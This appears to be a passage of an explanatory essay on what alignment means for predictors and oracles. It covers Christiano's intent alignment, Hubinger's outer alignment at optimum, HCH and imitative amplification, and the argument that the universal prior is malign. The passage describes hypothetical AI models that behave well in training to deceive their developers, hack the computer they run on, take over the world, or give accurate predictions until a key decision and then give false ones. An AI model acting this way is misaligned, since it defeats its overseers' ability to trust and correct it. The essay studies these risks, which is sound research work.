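# What It Means for an Oracle or Predictor to Be Aligned

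## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. Most of its vocabulary was developed for agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of a goal and could pursue a bad one. That vocabulary fits predictors awkwardly. A predictor is a system trained only for accuracy, such as a model that gives the chance of rain tomorrow or a language model that gives the chance of each possible next word in a text. People can get a lot of use out of such a system without letting it act on anything, and some proposals for building powerful AI safely rely on this. It is less clear what it would mean for a predictor to be aligned.

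In January 2020, Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in AI safety discussions, commented on a post by Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post discussed which training objectives are "outer aligned", roughly those that would give us a system we want if training succeeded completely. Its main example was a model that learns to imitate HCH, an idealised tree of humans who answer questions with the help of copies of the same tree. Dai asked whether the notion covered oracles and predictors in general or only a predictor of HCH. He could not say what "aligned", or "trying to do what we want", would mean for a predictor of anything else. Hubinger replied, "I'm not exactly sure what you're asking here," and answered Dai's other questions at more length in the same comment.

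Hubinger's puzzlement is understandable, since "trying to do what we want" seems like it could apply to anything. Explaining why it might not apply to a predictor requires some definitions.

### Predictors, oracles and loss functions

A small weather model, for example, receives readings of pressure, humidity and wind from one station every evening and gives a probability $p$ that it will rain there the next day. The outcome $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A loss function turns the forecast and the outcome into a score, where lower is better. A common choice is the squared error, $(p - y)^2$, which gives a forecast of 0.7 a score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Training repeatedly computes this loss over thousands of past days and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower it.

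The squared error has a property that matters for everything that follows. Suppose that on days like this one the chance of rain is $q$. The average loss from stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the forecast, so the average loss is lowest when $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the right one. The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and developers use it to train language models to predict the next word.

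An oracle is a system whose only intended output is answers to questions. The weather model becomes a very limited oracle when someone can type in a date and read off a number. A language model becomes a much broader one when a user types a question and reads a continuation that the model rates as likely. "Predictor" describes what a system was scored on in training, and "oracle" describes what people use it for, so a predictor can serve as an oracle. Some oracles are not predictors in the sense used here, such as a model trained on how much human judges approve of its answers.

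The weather model's score depends only on $p$ and $y$, so the formula has no term for a person who reads the forecast.

### What Christiano means by "aligned"

The idea of alignment as "trying" comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in April 2018 proposed calling an AI system $A$ aligned with an operator $H$ when $A$ is trying to do what $H$ wants it to do. He gave the same definition on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers, but used the more specific name "intent alignment".

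Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing her best for $H$. She may misunderstand an instruction, or miss a bad side effect because she doesn't know enough about the world. She may see the side effect but not realise that $H$ would mind it. She may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano doesn't count any of these mistakes against her alignment, because he uses the word to describe her motives, not her knowledge or ability. Teaching her more about $H$ would therefore make her a better assistant but not more aligned.

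Christiano gives the example of an assistant who goes to the shop to buy apples because she thinks $H$ likes them, when $H$ really prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that she is trying to do what $H$ wants. On the *de re* reading, the claim is about the particular thing she is trying to do, which is to buy apples. $H$ does not want apples, so the claim is false. On the *de dicto* reading, it is about the description she is acting on, "whatever $H$ wants", so the claim is true even though she is mistaken about what $H$ wants. Christiano means it *de dicto*. He adds that an aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask about the fruit first, given how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be.

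Christiano wrote up the definition after a long exchange in which Dai pressed him on how large a mistake it could excuse. One case they discussed was an AI that serves its user well but fails to notice that the user would object to "mindcrime", the creation of minds that suffer inside a computation. Christiano called this a moral error by a system that was still trying to do what its user wanted. He contrasted it with an AI that plots to kill everyone and hides the plan because it knows that nobody wants it carried out. Dai thought there must be some kind or severity of error beyond which "trying to do what I want" stops being true, and he asked for a more formal definition. He suggested measuring how much of the achievable value a system would realise if it had unlimited computing power. Christiano rejected this because it would judge designs on an unrealistic problem, and said he had no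 formal definition to offer instead.

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise" and said that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention", "incentive" and "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to infer a system's motive from the objective that training optimised it for. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that any given human is motivated by maximising fitness. He found "what $H$ wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he made clarifying it part of the alignment problem. He also remarked that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability. If the assistant cannot recognise $H$ or communicate with $H$, asking whether the two are aligned may not be meaningful.

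The researcher Rohin Shah read the definition as dividing the work of building good AI into motivation (getting the system to try to do the right thing) and competence (making it able to succeed). Shah liked the division because he thought it put the urgent difficulty under motivation. Dai worried that it put some urgent problems, such as defending people's values against manipulation by other AIs, under competence, where they would look less important. Predictors raise a more basic difficulty for the division, because it is hard to find anything in them that counts as motivation.

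### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano's definition applies to a finished system. Hubinger's terms divide the problem according to where training can go wrong.

Outer alignment is the question of whether a system that fully met its training objective would be one we want. Suppose the weather office stops using squared error and scores its model only on whether a yes-or-no forecast was right. The best possible model then answers "dry" whenever the chance of rain is below one half. A farmer with cut hay on the ground wants to know about a 40% chance of rain, but that model won't tell her. Further training cannot help, because the fault is in the scoring rule. Hubinger also counts the environment in which the score is computed as part of the rule. When Dai asked about a model that exploits a security hole to tamper with its own loss, Hubinger called that an outer alignment failure, because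 the ways a loss function can be hacked are part of its specification. He also argued for studying loss functions separately from the models that minimise them, because loss functions last. The task "train an image classifier" has stayed the same while researchers have replaced the networks they use for it and the results have kept improving.

Inner alignment concerns the model that training produces. Hubinger gave his usual illustration in his interview with AXRP. A developer trains a model on small mazes, rewards it for getting to the end, and marks the end of every maze with a green arrow. Then she runs it on larger mazes in which the arrow is at a random place in the middle. The model may fail to solve the larger mazes, go to the end as she hoped, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. She could not have predicted which from its behaviour on the small mazes, because there the arrow was always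 at the end. On Hubinger's account, the outcome depends on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Hubinger worries about the model that heads for the arrow, because it has kept its ability and is using it for something nobody asked for. A weather model could go wrong in a similar way without raising that worry. Suppose its training records include a flag that staff set by hand whenever they expected a storm, and the model comes to depend on it. When staff stop setting the flag, the forecasts get worse. Like the maze-solver, the model has learned the wrong cue, but it has only become a bad forecaster and is not skilfully pursuing anything else. In the paper he discussed on the podcast, Hubinger and four co-authors tied inner alignment to models that internally search through possible plans or actions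 and select among them by some criterion, which then serves as the model's own objective. That definition at least specifies what "trying" might consist of inside a machine. He has since used the term more loosely, for the whole contribution of architecture, inductive bias and optimisation procedure, which makes it possible to ask about the inner alignment of a weather model.

Four months after Dai's question, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) graded each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two measures of competitiveness. Some of the proposals rely on prediction, so Hubinger had to judge whether prediction was outer aligned, whether or not anyone had said what that meant in general.

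### Why the weather model fits badly

Christiano's definition is hard to apply to the weather model because it is unclear who $H$ is. $H$ could be the farmer, who wants to know when to cut her hay. It could also be a concert promoter with an open-air show on Saturday, who wants people to believe that it will be dry, or the engineer who trained the model, who wants a low average loss. The model has no information about any of them and gives every reader the same number. It could not make the assistant's mistake about the apples, because it does not represent anyone's tastes.

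I think the problem remains for predictors as such, even if the weather model is just too simple and Christiano's remark about very low capability covers it. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want, and an operator can converse with it, but its prediction loss still contains no term for the operator's wishes.

"Trying" is no easier to apply to the weather model than "what $H$ wants". The loss function shows what training selected for, but Christiano's point about reproductive fitness is a reason not to infer a motive from that. In Shah's terms, we can measure the model's competence precisely but can't identify any motivation.

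A model that supplies the accurate forecasts its operator wants is doing what she wants, but this doesn't show that it is trying to, as Christiano's definition requires. Judging alignment by accuracy also fits poorly with the rest of the definition, which excuses honest mistakes. If accuracy is all the operator wants, the model can fail her only by being inaccurate, and inaccuracy seems to be that kind of mistake. A very bad weather model would then count as just as aligned as an excellent one.

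The operator does not always want an accurate prediction. Suppose a programmer gives a language model the first half of a carelessly written file and asks for the rest. Careless files tend to stay careless, so an accurate prediction of the second half contains bugs, and a better predictor may reproduce them more faithfully, but the programmer wanted working code. If a human assistant understood this and handed over buggy code anyway, she would clearly be misaligned under Christiano's definition. With the predictor, it is hard to say whether the system was misaligned or the programmer asked it the wrong question.

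HCH avoids some of this trouble because the predictor's target is made up of people, who can try to help. Rainfall involves no intentions that a predictor could copy, and people who write internet text have many conflicting ones.

There are several answers to Dai's question. Hubinger judges a predictor by its target, so a perfect imitation of HCH is aligned if HCH is. Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* defends the outer alignment of prediction more generally. It treats the best-known threat, that some possible explanations of the data might be hostile programs, as an inner alignment problem. Another view is that a predictor can be safe to use without being aligned, because safety need not come from its motives. A further view makes honesty the standard, so that a predictor is aligned if its answers match what it actually expects. Finally, a predictor could be required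 to be indifferent to the effects of its answers. This idea is behind the design that Dai had examined in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), a few months before he put his question to Hubinger.

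## Judging a predictor by a known target: the case of HCH

Hubinger used HCH as the target for judging a predictor. Christiano had described HCH in 2016 as the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

### Fifteen people and a bridge

Christiano starts with a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So when Hugh asks it something, he gets the answer of another Hugh, who also had a machine, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

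A small version stops three levels below the top and allows each Hugh two helpers. That makes one Hugh at the top, two below him, four below them and eight at the bottom, or fifteen in all. Suppose a town council asks the top Hugh whether it would be cheaper over thirty years to repair an old bridge or to replace it. He asks one helper for the total cost of repairing it and the other for the total cost of replacing it. Each of them splits his question into the cost of the building work and the cost of upkeep afterwards. The four Hughs who get those questions split them again, and the eight at the bottom answer from the price lists on their desks. With invented figures, it might go like this:

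| Question at the third row of the tree | Answers from the two Hughs below | Answer passed up |
|---|---|---|
| What does the repair cost? | Materials £200,000; labour £300,000 | £500,000 |
| What does upkeep of the repaired bridge cost? | Routine work £600,000; resurfacing £100,000 | £700,000 |
| What does a new bridge cost? | Demolition £150,000; construction £800,000 | £950,000 |
| What does upkeep of the new bridge cost? | Routine work £150,000; repainting £50,000 | £200,000 |

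The top Hugh's two helpers add these up and report £1.2 million for repair and £1.15 million for replacement. He tells the council that replacement is £50,000 cheaper and, if he is careful, that the gap is small compared with the likely errors in the estimates. The Hugh who priced the paint did not need to know that the council was considering replacement.

Full HCH has infinitely many levels. A commenter on Christiano's post described how a real system might approximate it. Level zero is a predictor's learned imitation of Hugh working alone, and each further level is a learned imitation that builds on the level below. Each level takes another training run, so no one could reach the limit. Christiano distinguished this method from asking a predictor directly what HCH would say. He expected the level-by-level method to predict HCH less accurately, but it is much easier to carry out.

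### Training a model to imitate its own user

Imitative amplification is the training method whose target is HCH. Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model $M$. Training then adjusts $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, and the loss is the difference between $M$'s answer and the human's.

At the start $M$ is useless, so Hugh with $M$ does about as well as Hugh alone, and $M$ learns to answer like an unaided Hugh. Now Hugh has something worth consulting. His answers improve, and $M$ learns to match a Hugh with one row of helpers. Another round adds another row. Training has nothing left to correct once

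$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M),$$

which means that the model answers every question just as a human with access to the model would. That is how Christiano defined Hugh's machine, so the optimum is HCH. Hugh doesn't have to be present for all of this. Hubinger notes that $M$ can stand in for him part of the time, for example on questions where it is confident.

The optimum is exactly HCH only if the training data keep growing. If the data in the bridge example contained only the council's question, $M$ could reach zero loss by agreeing with a Hugh who had consulted $M$, even if $M$ had given him a nonsensical answer about the price of labour. Nobody would have scored that answer. The data must therefore also include the questions the Hughs pass to one another, then the questions those raise, and so on. Exact HCH would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Hubinger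 leaves the gap between this ideal and actual training to inner alignment, but how a model behaves on questions outside its data is a problem for every kind of predictor.

### The definition

Hubinger's test applies to a loss function. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of models, each a function from inputs to outputs, and let $L(M)$ be the loss of model $M$. The optimal models are

$$\mathcal{M}^* = \{M \in \mathcal{M} : L(M) = \min_{M' \in \mathcal{M}} L(M')\}.$$

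The loss $L$ is outer aligned at optimum if every model in $\mathcal{M}^*$ is trying to do what we want. Hubinger let $\mathcal{M}$ contain all functions to make the definition fully general, though he admitted that this was far too many. Because the definition covers every optimal model, a single one with bad aims is enough for the loss to fail, however unlikely training is to find that model.

A reader asked why the definition says "trying", since an optimal model would surely do what we want. Hubinger kept the word because HCH makes honest mistakes, such as when all fifteen Hughs underestimate the price of steel. If the definition didn't allow for these mistakes, as Christiano's does, neither HCH nor a perfect imitation of it would count as aligned.

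Hubinger argued that what happens at the optimum matters, even though no training run will reach it. His reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A loss function can work well with today's models and fail when stronger models reach a lower loss. He argued that this is less likely if we know that the loss is aligned at its lowest point.

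He went through four ways in which the law operates. A measure may track the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, or it may merely correlate with the goal, so that raising the measure does nothing for the goal. He thought alignment at the optimum almost entirely rules out these two problems. Optimisation can also favour models that score highly because of errors in the measure, and a system with other aims can exploit the measure on purpose. These last two problems vanish only in the limit. Before that point, a model might still have learned a proxy for the objective, or might be behaving well in training to deceive its developers. This is a real weakness in the argument, because no model anyone builds will reach the limit.

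### Optima that nobody can describe

Hubinger argued for imitation by comparing it with other ways of training a model with human help. In approval-based amplification, the human consults the model while judging one of its answers, and training raises the approval that the answer gets. Hubinger pointed out that the human's helpers are then also models trained for approval, so the result is a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximise approval from the part of the tree below them. The optimal model therefore doesn't simply give whichever answer HCH would approve of most. The Hugh who checks the repair estimate, for example, would be relying on a model that gives him whatever figures he will find convincing. Hubinger didn't consider such a tree safe, because people often game each other's approval.

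One could ask the humans to write down their own answer first and then rate how close the model came. This seems to amount to imitation. Hubinger doubted that writing an answer first would help, since the humans still see the model's answer before they rate it, which could change how they think about the rating.

In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's bad arguments. Hubinger thought that some false claims might be easier to defend than true ones, because they offer fewer points of attack or have more rhetorical force. His more basic complaint was that nobody knows what optimal play looks like. We can reason about HCH by thinking about people and the questions they pass on, but to reason about debate we would have to understand superhuman play in a game where a move can be any string of characters.

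*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) surveys ways of using AI to help people check AI, and calls the results so far promising but mixed. In the experiments it covers, debate helped only when there was an asymmetry of knowledge. A model called CriticGPT beat individual humans at evaluation, but a human working with it did no better than the model alone. None of these systems came close to optimal play, so the results don't show what the optimum is, but they suggest that we can't tell from the rules of debate how well it will work.

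The contrast with imitation may be less sharp than Hubinger made it. The researcher William Saunders argued that, without further restrictions, imitation belongs in the same class as approval-based training. A Hugh who is stuck could tell his helpers to search through many possible answers and return the one he would like best. A perfect imitation of him would run the same search for approval, even though approval was not part of the loss. Saunders favoured imitation for any problem that people can solve without such a search, but he worried that they would need one for many problems. One can forbid the Hughs to search this way, but Saunders thought it might take a lot more alignment work to find restrictions that still left the system highly capable.

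Christiano reportedly moved away from imitation for another reason, which is that the human with helpers eventually becomes better than any model of the available size can be. The nearest imitation of a brilliant answer may then be a bad answer, unless nearness is measured in a rather sophisticated way. Hugh could perhaps simplify his answers to suit the model, as a teacher does for a child. But in this case we could know the optimum and still know little about the best model we could actually train.

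### Where the alignment comes from

Hubinger argued that HCH is aligned because "HCH is just a bunch of humans after all," and he thought that humans with sensible instructions had a strong claim to being aligned as a group. In his overview of proposals, he added that a lot depends on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. Since the tree contains only humans, he hoped that all the optimisation in it would come from people whose conduct we can control, rather than from memetic selection, in which ideas take hold because they are good at spreading.

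The loss function matters little to this argument. Suppose Hugh owns a construction firm and wants the contract for a new bridge. The training method is the same, and its optimum is still an exact imitation of Hugh consulting copies of himself, but the council now gets figures that favour replacement. Only Hugh changed, so the alignment in the original case must have come from him.

Rainfall and internet text have no one in Hugh's role to supply it. A share price depends on people who mostly intend to make money, but a perfect forecast of the price is not an attempt to make money for them or anyone else. We can write down the set of optimal models for any of these targets, but we can't use the definition to judge them until someone answers Dai's question. Finnveden replies that imitating a human is a case of prediction, so the two should be judged the same way. This reply extends the view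 to every target, but it needs an argument that doesn't rely on Hugh.

### Models that give the same answers

Even for HCH, the imitated people could be trying to help without the model that imitates them trying to help. A commenter called Ofer used this distinction to argue that no loss function is outer aligned at optimum. Given an optimal model $M$, one can construct $M'$, which gives the same answers but begins each run by hacking the operating system or creating minds that suffer. A loss that depends only on answers is the same for both, so $M'$ is also optimal, even though it is clearly not trying to do what we want.

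Ofer allowed an exception for losses that depend on something besides the output, such as a regularisation term, which penalises complexity. The hacking routine makes $M'$ more complicated than $M$, so $M'$ might no longer be optimal. But such a penalty can also make a simple, slightly inaccurate model score better than an exact imitation, and then the optimum is no longer HCH.

Hubinger's own answer was to count every input and output channel as part of the function. Hacking the computer is then an output, so $M$ and $M'$ have different outputs. This deals with the hacking only if the loss also scores that channel, and it isn't clear what the right score would be, because HCH is a tree of people with no operating system to compare against. Counting every channel doesn't seem to deal with the suffering minds at all, because they could exist entirely inside the computation without affecting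 any channel.

Finnveden preferred to ignore side channels, meaning any effect a system has other than through its intended output. In the discussion of *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, he argued that a definition that includes them would count any model with a powerful side channel as misaligned, even if nothing in training encouraged the model to use it. He suspected that ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, does not encourage this. He also thought it useful to be able to discuss an abstract model of an agent and handle its side effects separately.

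Shah replied that this makes the system look aligned by leaving out the actions through which it could do harm. If our description includes only safe actions, a model that wants to kill as many people as possible is also safe under that description, and calling it aligned defeats the purpose of the word. He thought that with all the channels included, the optimal policy would be to take over the world and feed itself inputs whose answers it already knew.

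Shah's objection seems stronger against a weather model than against an imitation of HCH. A weather model's number between 0 and 1 can't do much by itself, but a long written answer from a very capable system could manipulate its reader. Restricting the imitator to text therefore doesn't remove every unsafe action, and it is still worth asking whether its text is what a well-meaning Hugh would write. But if we ignore side channels, "trying" describes a pattern of answers rather than a motive, which differs from what Christiano meant by it.

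Hubinger later gave more weight to the imitator's internals. He thought a model that merely behaves like some person, Bob, is probably not safe to amplify, because its objective may only happen to produce Bob-like behaviour. Even a model that is trying to imitate a safe target could seek more computing power to imitate it better. He believed fairly simple designs could avoid this if the model's objective concerned only its own outputs, not the state of the world, and if its concept of an output stayed the same whatever else it learned. He acknowledged that these conditions were not quite enough.

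### Whether HCH is aligned

A large enough tree of people can execute any computer program by hand, with each person carrying out one small step. One of those programs could be a hostile AI. To prevent this, Hubinger proposed instructing the humans not to run arbitrary programs, and said any resulting loss of ability was a problem of competitiveness, not alignment.

One reply was that this makes HCH trivially aligned. If we tell every Hugh to answer only simple arithmetic questions, the tree will never harm anyone, but it also won't advise the council about its bridge. Calling HCH aligned therefore seems meaningless unless we also say how capable it has to be. Hubinger called this a good point and revised his claim to say that an HCH made of actual humans with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for a specific person, because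 nobody knows what strange things might be needed to reach a given level of ability. The revised claim is more reasonable, but it is a guess about particular people and instructions, and we can't infer it from the loss function. Christiano's original description had already noted that the more guarded Hugh is, the less capable the system will be and the more likely it is to reflect his interests.

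How much each person sees matters too. A persuasive but wrong philosophical argument, or a blackmail threat, might corrupt one Hugh, who could then pass the argument or threat on to others. Researchers therefore considered giving each human only a tiny amount of information at a time. But it is unclear how people who see so little could do anything complicated without running a program they don't understand. Hubinger thought the humans need to see a lot, which leaves them open to such arguments and threats.

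Critics also pointed out that human society is made up of humans, yet often does things that no intelligent person would have decided on. HCH has an advantage here because copies of one person don't have conflicting interests, but they do share blind spots. If Hugh is overconfident about moral questions, consulting more Hughs won't correct his overconfidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed the point about groups in an exchange with Christiano, arguing that a whole made of aligned parts need not be aligned. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who answers notes in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that the system as a whole could understand Chinese while the man inside could not express his own taste in restaurant orders. In the same way, good people could operate the parts of a machine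 without their goodness influencing what the machine does. In Yudkowsky's view, an agent's alignment applies to the things the agent understands.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Hessian-free optimisation is a method of training neural networks that is hard to grasp without calculus. Yudkowsky didn't see how any number of these workers, working in sequence, could invent it unless they were executing an AI program that none of them understood.

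Christiano answered that he had never argued that a whole is aligned because its parts are. In his view misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that add none. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he hoped to resolve it by experiments on simple tasks. The bridge is an easier case for him than Yudkowsky's example, because the top Hugh knows what a repair cost is and can notice a suspicious one, whereas nobody in the tree could notice the problem in Yudkowsky's example.

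On exact imitation, Yudkowsky was more favourable than one might expect. He agreed that an exact imitation of a person is as aligned as the person, and he considered some people, Christiano among them, reasonably aligned. He also saw a specific benefit. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. The outputs of an exact imitation would have the properties of the person's own outputs and no hidden extras. (This doesn't answer Ofer, whose $M'$ does its damage without changing an output.)

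Yudkowsky worried that an AI would have to be more capable than a human to imitate one exactly, just as a human needs all of a pocket calculator's abilities in addition to her own to imitate the calculator. Developers would then need a dangerously powerful system before they could start making a safe one. A less exact imitation might be fine if it behaved just like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ, but if it was only good enough to fool a human observer, there would be no guarantee about anything a human can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan didn't rely on it. He wanted stronger overseers to examine weaker models, so that an imperfect imitation would be less competent without being less aligned. Hubinger's definition doesn't distinguish between these kinds of imperfect imitation, because it covers only models with the lowest possible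 loss.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Hubinger's exact claim seems to have had no new defence in these two years, and he has described outer alignment differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he described it as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which is hard because people can't establish the truth about behaviour too complex for them to follow. This description doesn't mention a loss function's optimum. It changes the emphasis without retracting the earlier claim, but it places the problem in the process of supervision, as Yudkowsky and Christiano had come to do.

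The idea of composing a strong system from smaller, safe pieces still has supporters. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) builds on iterated amplification, the family of methods that includes the imitative version. The paper sees an advantage over debate in that amplification builds alignment directly into a strong system. It also says the method relies on people's ability to divide a complex task safely into parts that weak AI systems can solve independently, which is the assumption Yudkowsky questioned. The paper cites findings that models trained on simple examples stay aligned on more complex ones. These findings are encouraging, but they concern models that people have trained and tested, so they are only weak evidence about an unlimited tree.

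The 2026 post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* rejects amplification as a practical method. It separates iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) from another part of Christiano's programme, the idea of agents that do only what their supervisors would want them to do. Someone can therefore still aim for such agents while giving up on HCH as the way to build them.

Recent AI progress gives another, newer reason to doubt that HCH would be capable enough. AI companies seem to be getting much of their progress in reasoning from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, not from amplified imitation of people. Perhaps current language models don't reason well enough to benefit from amplification. But human reasoning, or reasoning without new evidence from the world, may also have limits that adding more helpers can't overcome. In that case,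 a perfect imitation of HCH might be aligned in Hubinger's sense but unable to do the work people wanted it for.

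## The view that perfect prediction is aligned whatever the target

In his 2020 survey of eleven proposals, Hubinger thought imitative amplification was probably outer aligned, because its optimum is HCH. But he thought two proposals whose predictor doesn't imitate a human would probably fail at the optimum, so a perfect version of either might be more dangerous than a mediocre one.

One of them is microscope AI. Its developers train a predictor on data they want to understand, such as decades of medical records. They then use transparency tools to work out what the neural network has learned, and base their own decisions on those findings instead of using the model's predictions. Chris Olah, a researcher who develops such tools, compared this to a telescope, which teaches an astronomer much more about stars than about telescopes. The developers also use the tools to check that the model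 isn't doing any optimisation of its own.

The other is STEM AI, a model trained only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The developers use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. A model that has very little information about people should be much worse at tricking them.

Hubinger's verdict on microscope AI relied on Christiano's argument that the "universal prior" is malign. Hubinger reasoned that a model can reach the lowest possible loss on a prediction task only by doing something like Bayesian inference on that prior, so if such inference is malign, perfect prediction is too. He described his verdict on STEM AI as similar, but he based it on the claim that the best STEM AIs would have convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned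 at Optimum*, Finnveden took both verdicts to rest on the universal prior, and he devoted most of his reply to it.

### The universal prior

A prior says how plausible each possible explanation is before any data come in, and Bayesian inference then shifts weight towards the explanations that fit the data. In the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, the explanations are all the computer programs there are. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

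$$P(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Predicting the next digit means comparing $P(x0)$ with $P(x1)$. Suppose a weather station records 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, its record so far is 0101, and only two programs fit that record. A 10-bit program alternates forever, and a 13-bit program alternates for four days and then prints 1 every day. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the chance of rain tomorrow is 1/9. If tomorrow is dry, the longer program is ruled out.

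Nobody can compute the universal prior, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually print. It serves as an ideal of inference. There is also more than one universal prior, since a program's length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Running time doesn't affect the prior. A program that repeats a step $10^{100}$ times may be shorter than one that repeats it 7,348,291,605 times, because the first number can be written more briefly.

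### How hostile agents could get into a prediction

Mark Xu set out Christiano's argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we use the universal prior to predict what a certain woman will type next. One suitable program simulates her and her surroundings, and another simulates the whole Earth. A program that simulates the entire universe from the beginning may be shorter than either, because the early universe is simpler to describe than the Earth, but it needs many extra bits to pick out her keystrokes. A fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours and print what she types. If their universe is simple enough, this program could be the shortest.

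Xu invented a programming language to show that the shortest program for a task can be an indirect one. Every character must be typed ten times, except in quoted text, and the language keeps Python's command for running such text as a program. The shortest program for almost any task is therefore an ordinary Python program inside that command. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

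The argument starts from the idea that very simple rules can produce complicated worlds. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. Evolution probably happens in many such worlds, and in some it produces agents who have preferences and make plans. Agents who work out that their physics is simple can infer that a short program generates their world and therefore has some weight in the universal prior. The program must also specify which part of the simulated world to read as its output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The agents can look for places that are easy to specify and take control of them.

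People could do this too, in principle. One program in the universal prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. (This program is too long to have much weight.)

A comment in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how the agents might then choose what to print. They sample civilisations, find the data to which those civilisations apply this kind of inference, and prioritise cases where their own universe has a high prior weight and a corrupted answer would benefit them greatly. They print the data correctly for as long as necessary, so their program fits as well as the honest programs do and Bayesian inference doesn't remove it. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they print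 whatever will lead to the outcome they want.

Xu argued that a program that predicts well and then gives false predictions need not be longer than one that just predicts well. The program contains only some laws of physics, a starting arrangement and a place to read the output, and the agents come up with the plan to lie themselves.

Christiano also considered whether rival groups of agents would cancel each other out. They might not, because a program's weight falls so fast with its length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. A hundred equally simple universes could also each try to take control in one case out of a hundred. Another objection is that the agents appear too late to control the simplest outputs, such as a cell read from the first moment of their world. Christiano answered that programs without such agents have the same handicap, since they too must specify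 when to start reading. The computation needed to simulate other worlds is a more serious problem for the argument. The universal prior ignores running time, but the agents must supply the computing power, and they might prefer to use it for things they value directly.

Xu roughly estimated 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, then widened the total of 16 to a range of 10 to 1,000. He guessed that specifying the circumstances of an important decision made with the universal prior takes at least a million bytes, so a few hundred bytes for the agents' universe would add little. The agents can also ignore cases they don't care about. Xu guessed that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion versions of the prior, and one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these cases would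 multiply the agents' weight in them by between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$.

A factor of that size corresponds to only 30 to 40 bits, or four to five bytes. An error of ten bytes in any of Xu's estimates would change the result by a factor of $2^{80}$. His estimates make the argument hard to dismiss, but we can't determine from them whether the agents' programs would outweigh the honest ones. Xu described the argument as closer to a claim that at least one suitable universe exists than to a claim about all of them.

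The argument is still disputed. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to give it some credence because the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is running on a computer in the world it predicts. He thought this mistake might leave an opening for an attack, though he kept many reservations. A commenter on Wyeth's piece pointed out that any real machine could only approximate the universal prior, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation. Hubinger had included a similar caveat in his survey. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claimed that the argument depends little on the universal prior and that a more general one could replace it. If he is right, it is not very reassuring that no real machine can run the universal prior exactly.

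### Finnveden's reply

Finnveden didn't dispute that most universal priors may be malign, but he denied that this makes prediction outer misaligned. He first pointed out that imitation is a kind of prediction. A model that imitates Hugh predicts what Hugh would write and then writes it. If hostile agents can hide among the explanations of medical records, they can also hide among the explanations of Hugh's answers. Hubinger therefore couldn't judge imitative amplification outer aligned and the other proposals outer misaligned just because the others rely on prediction.

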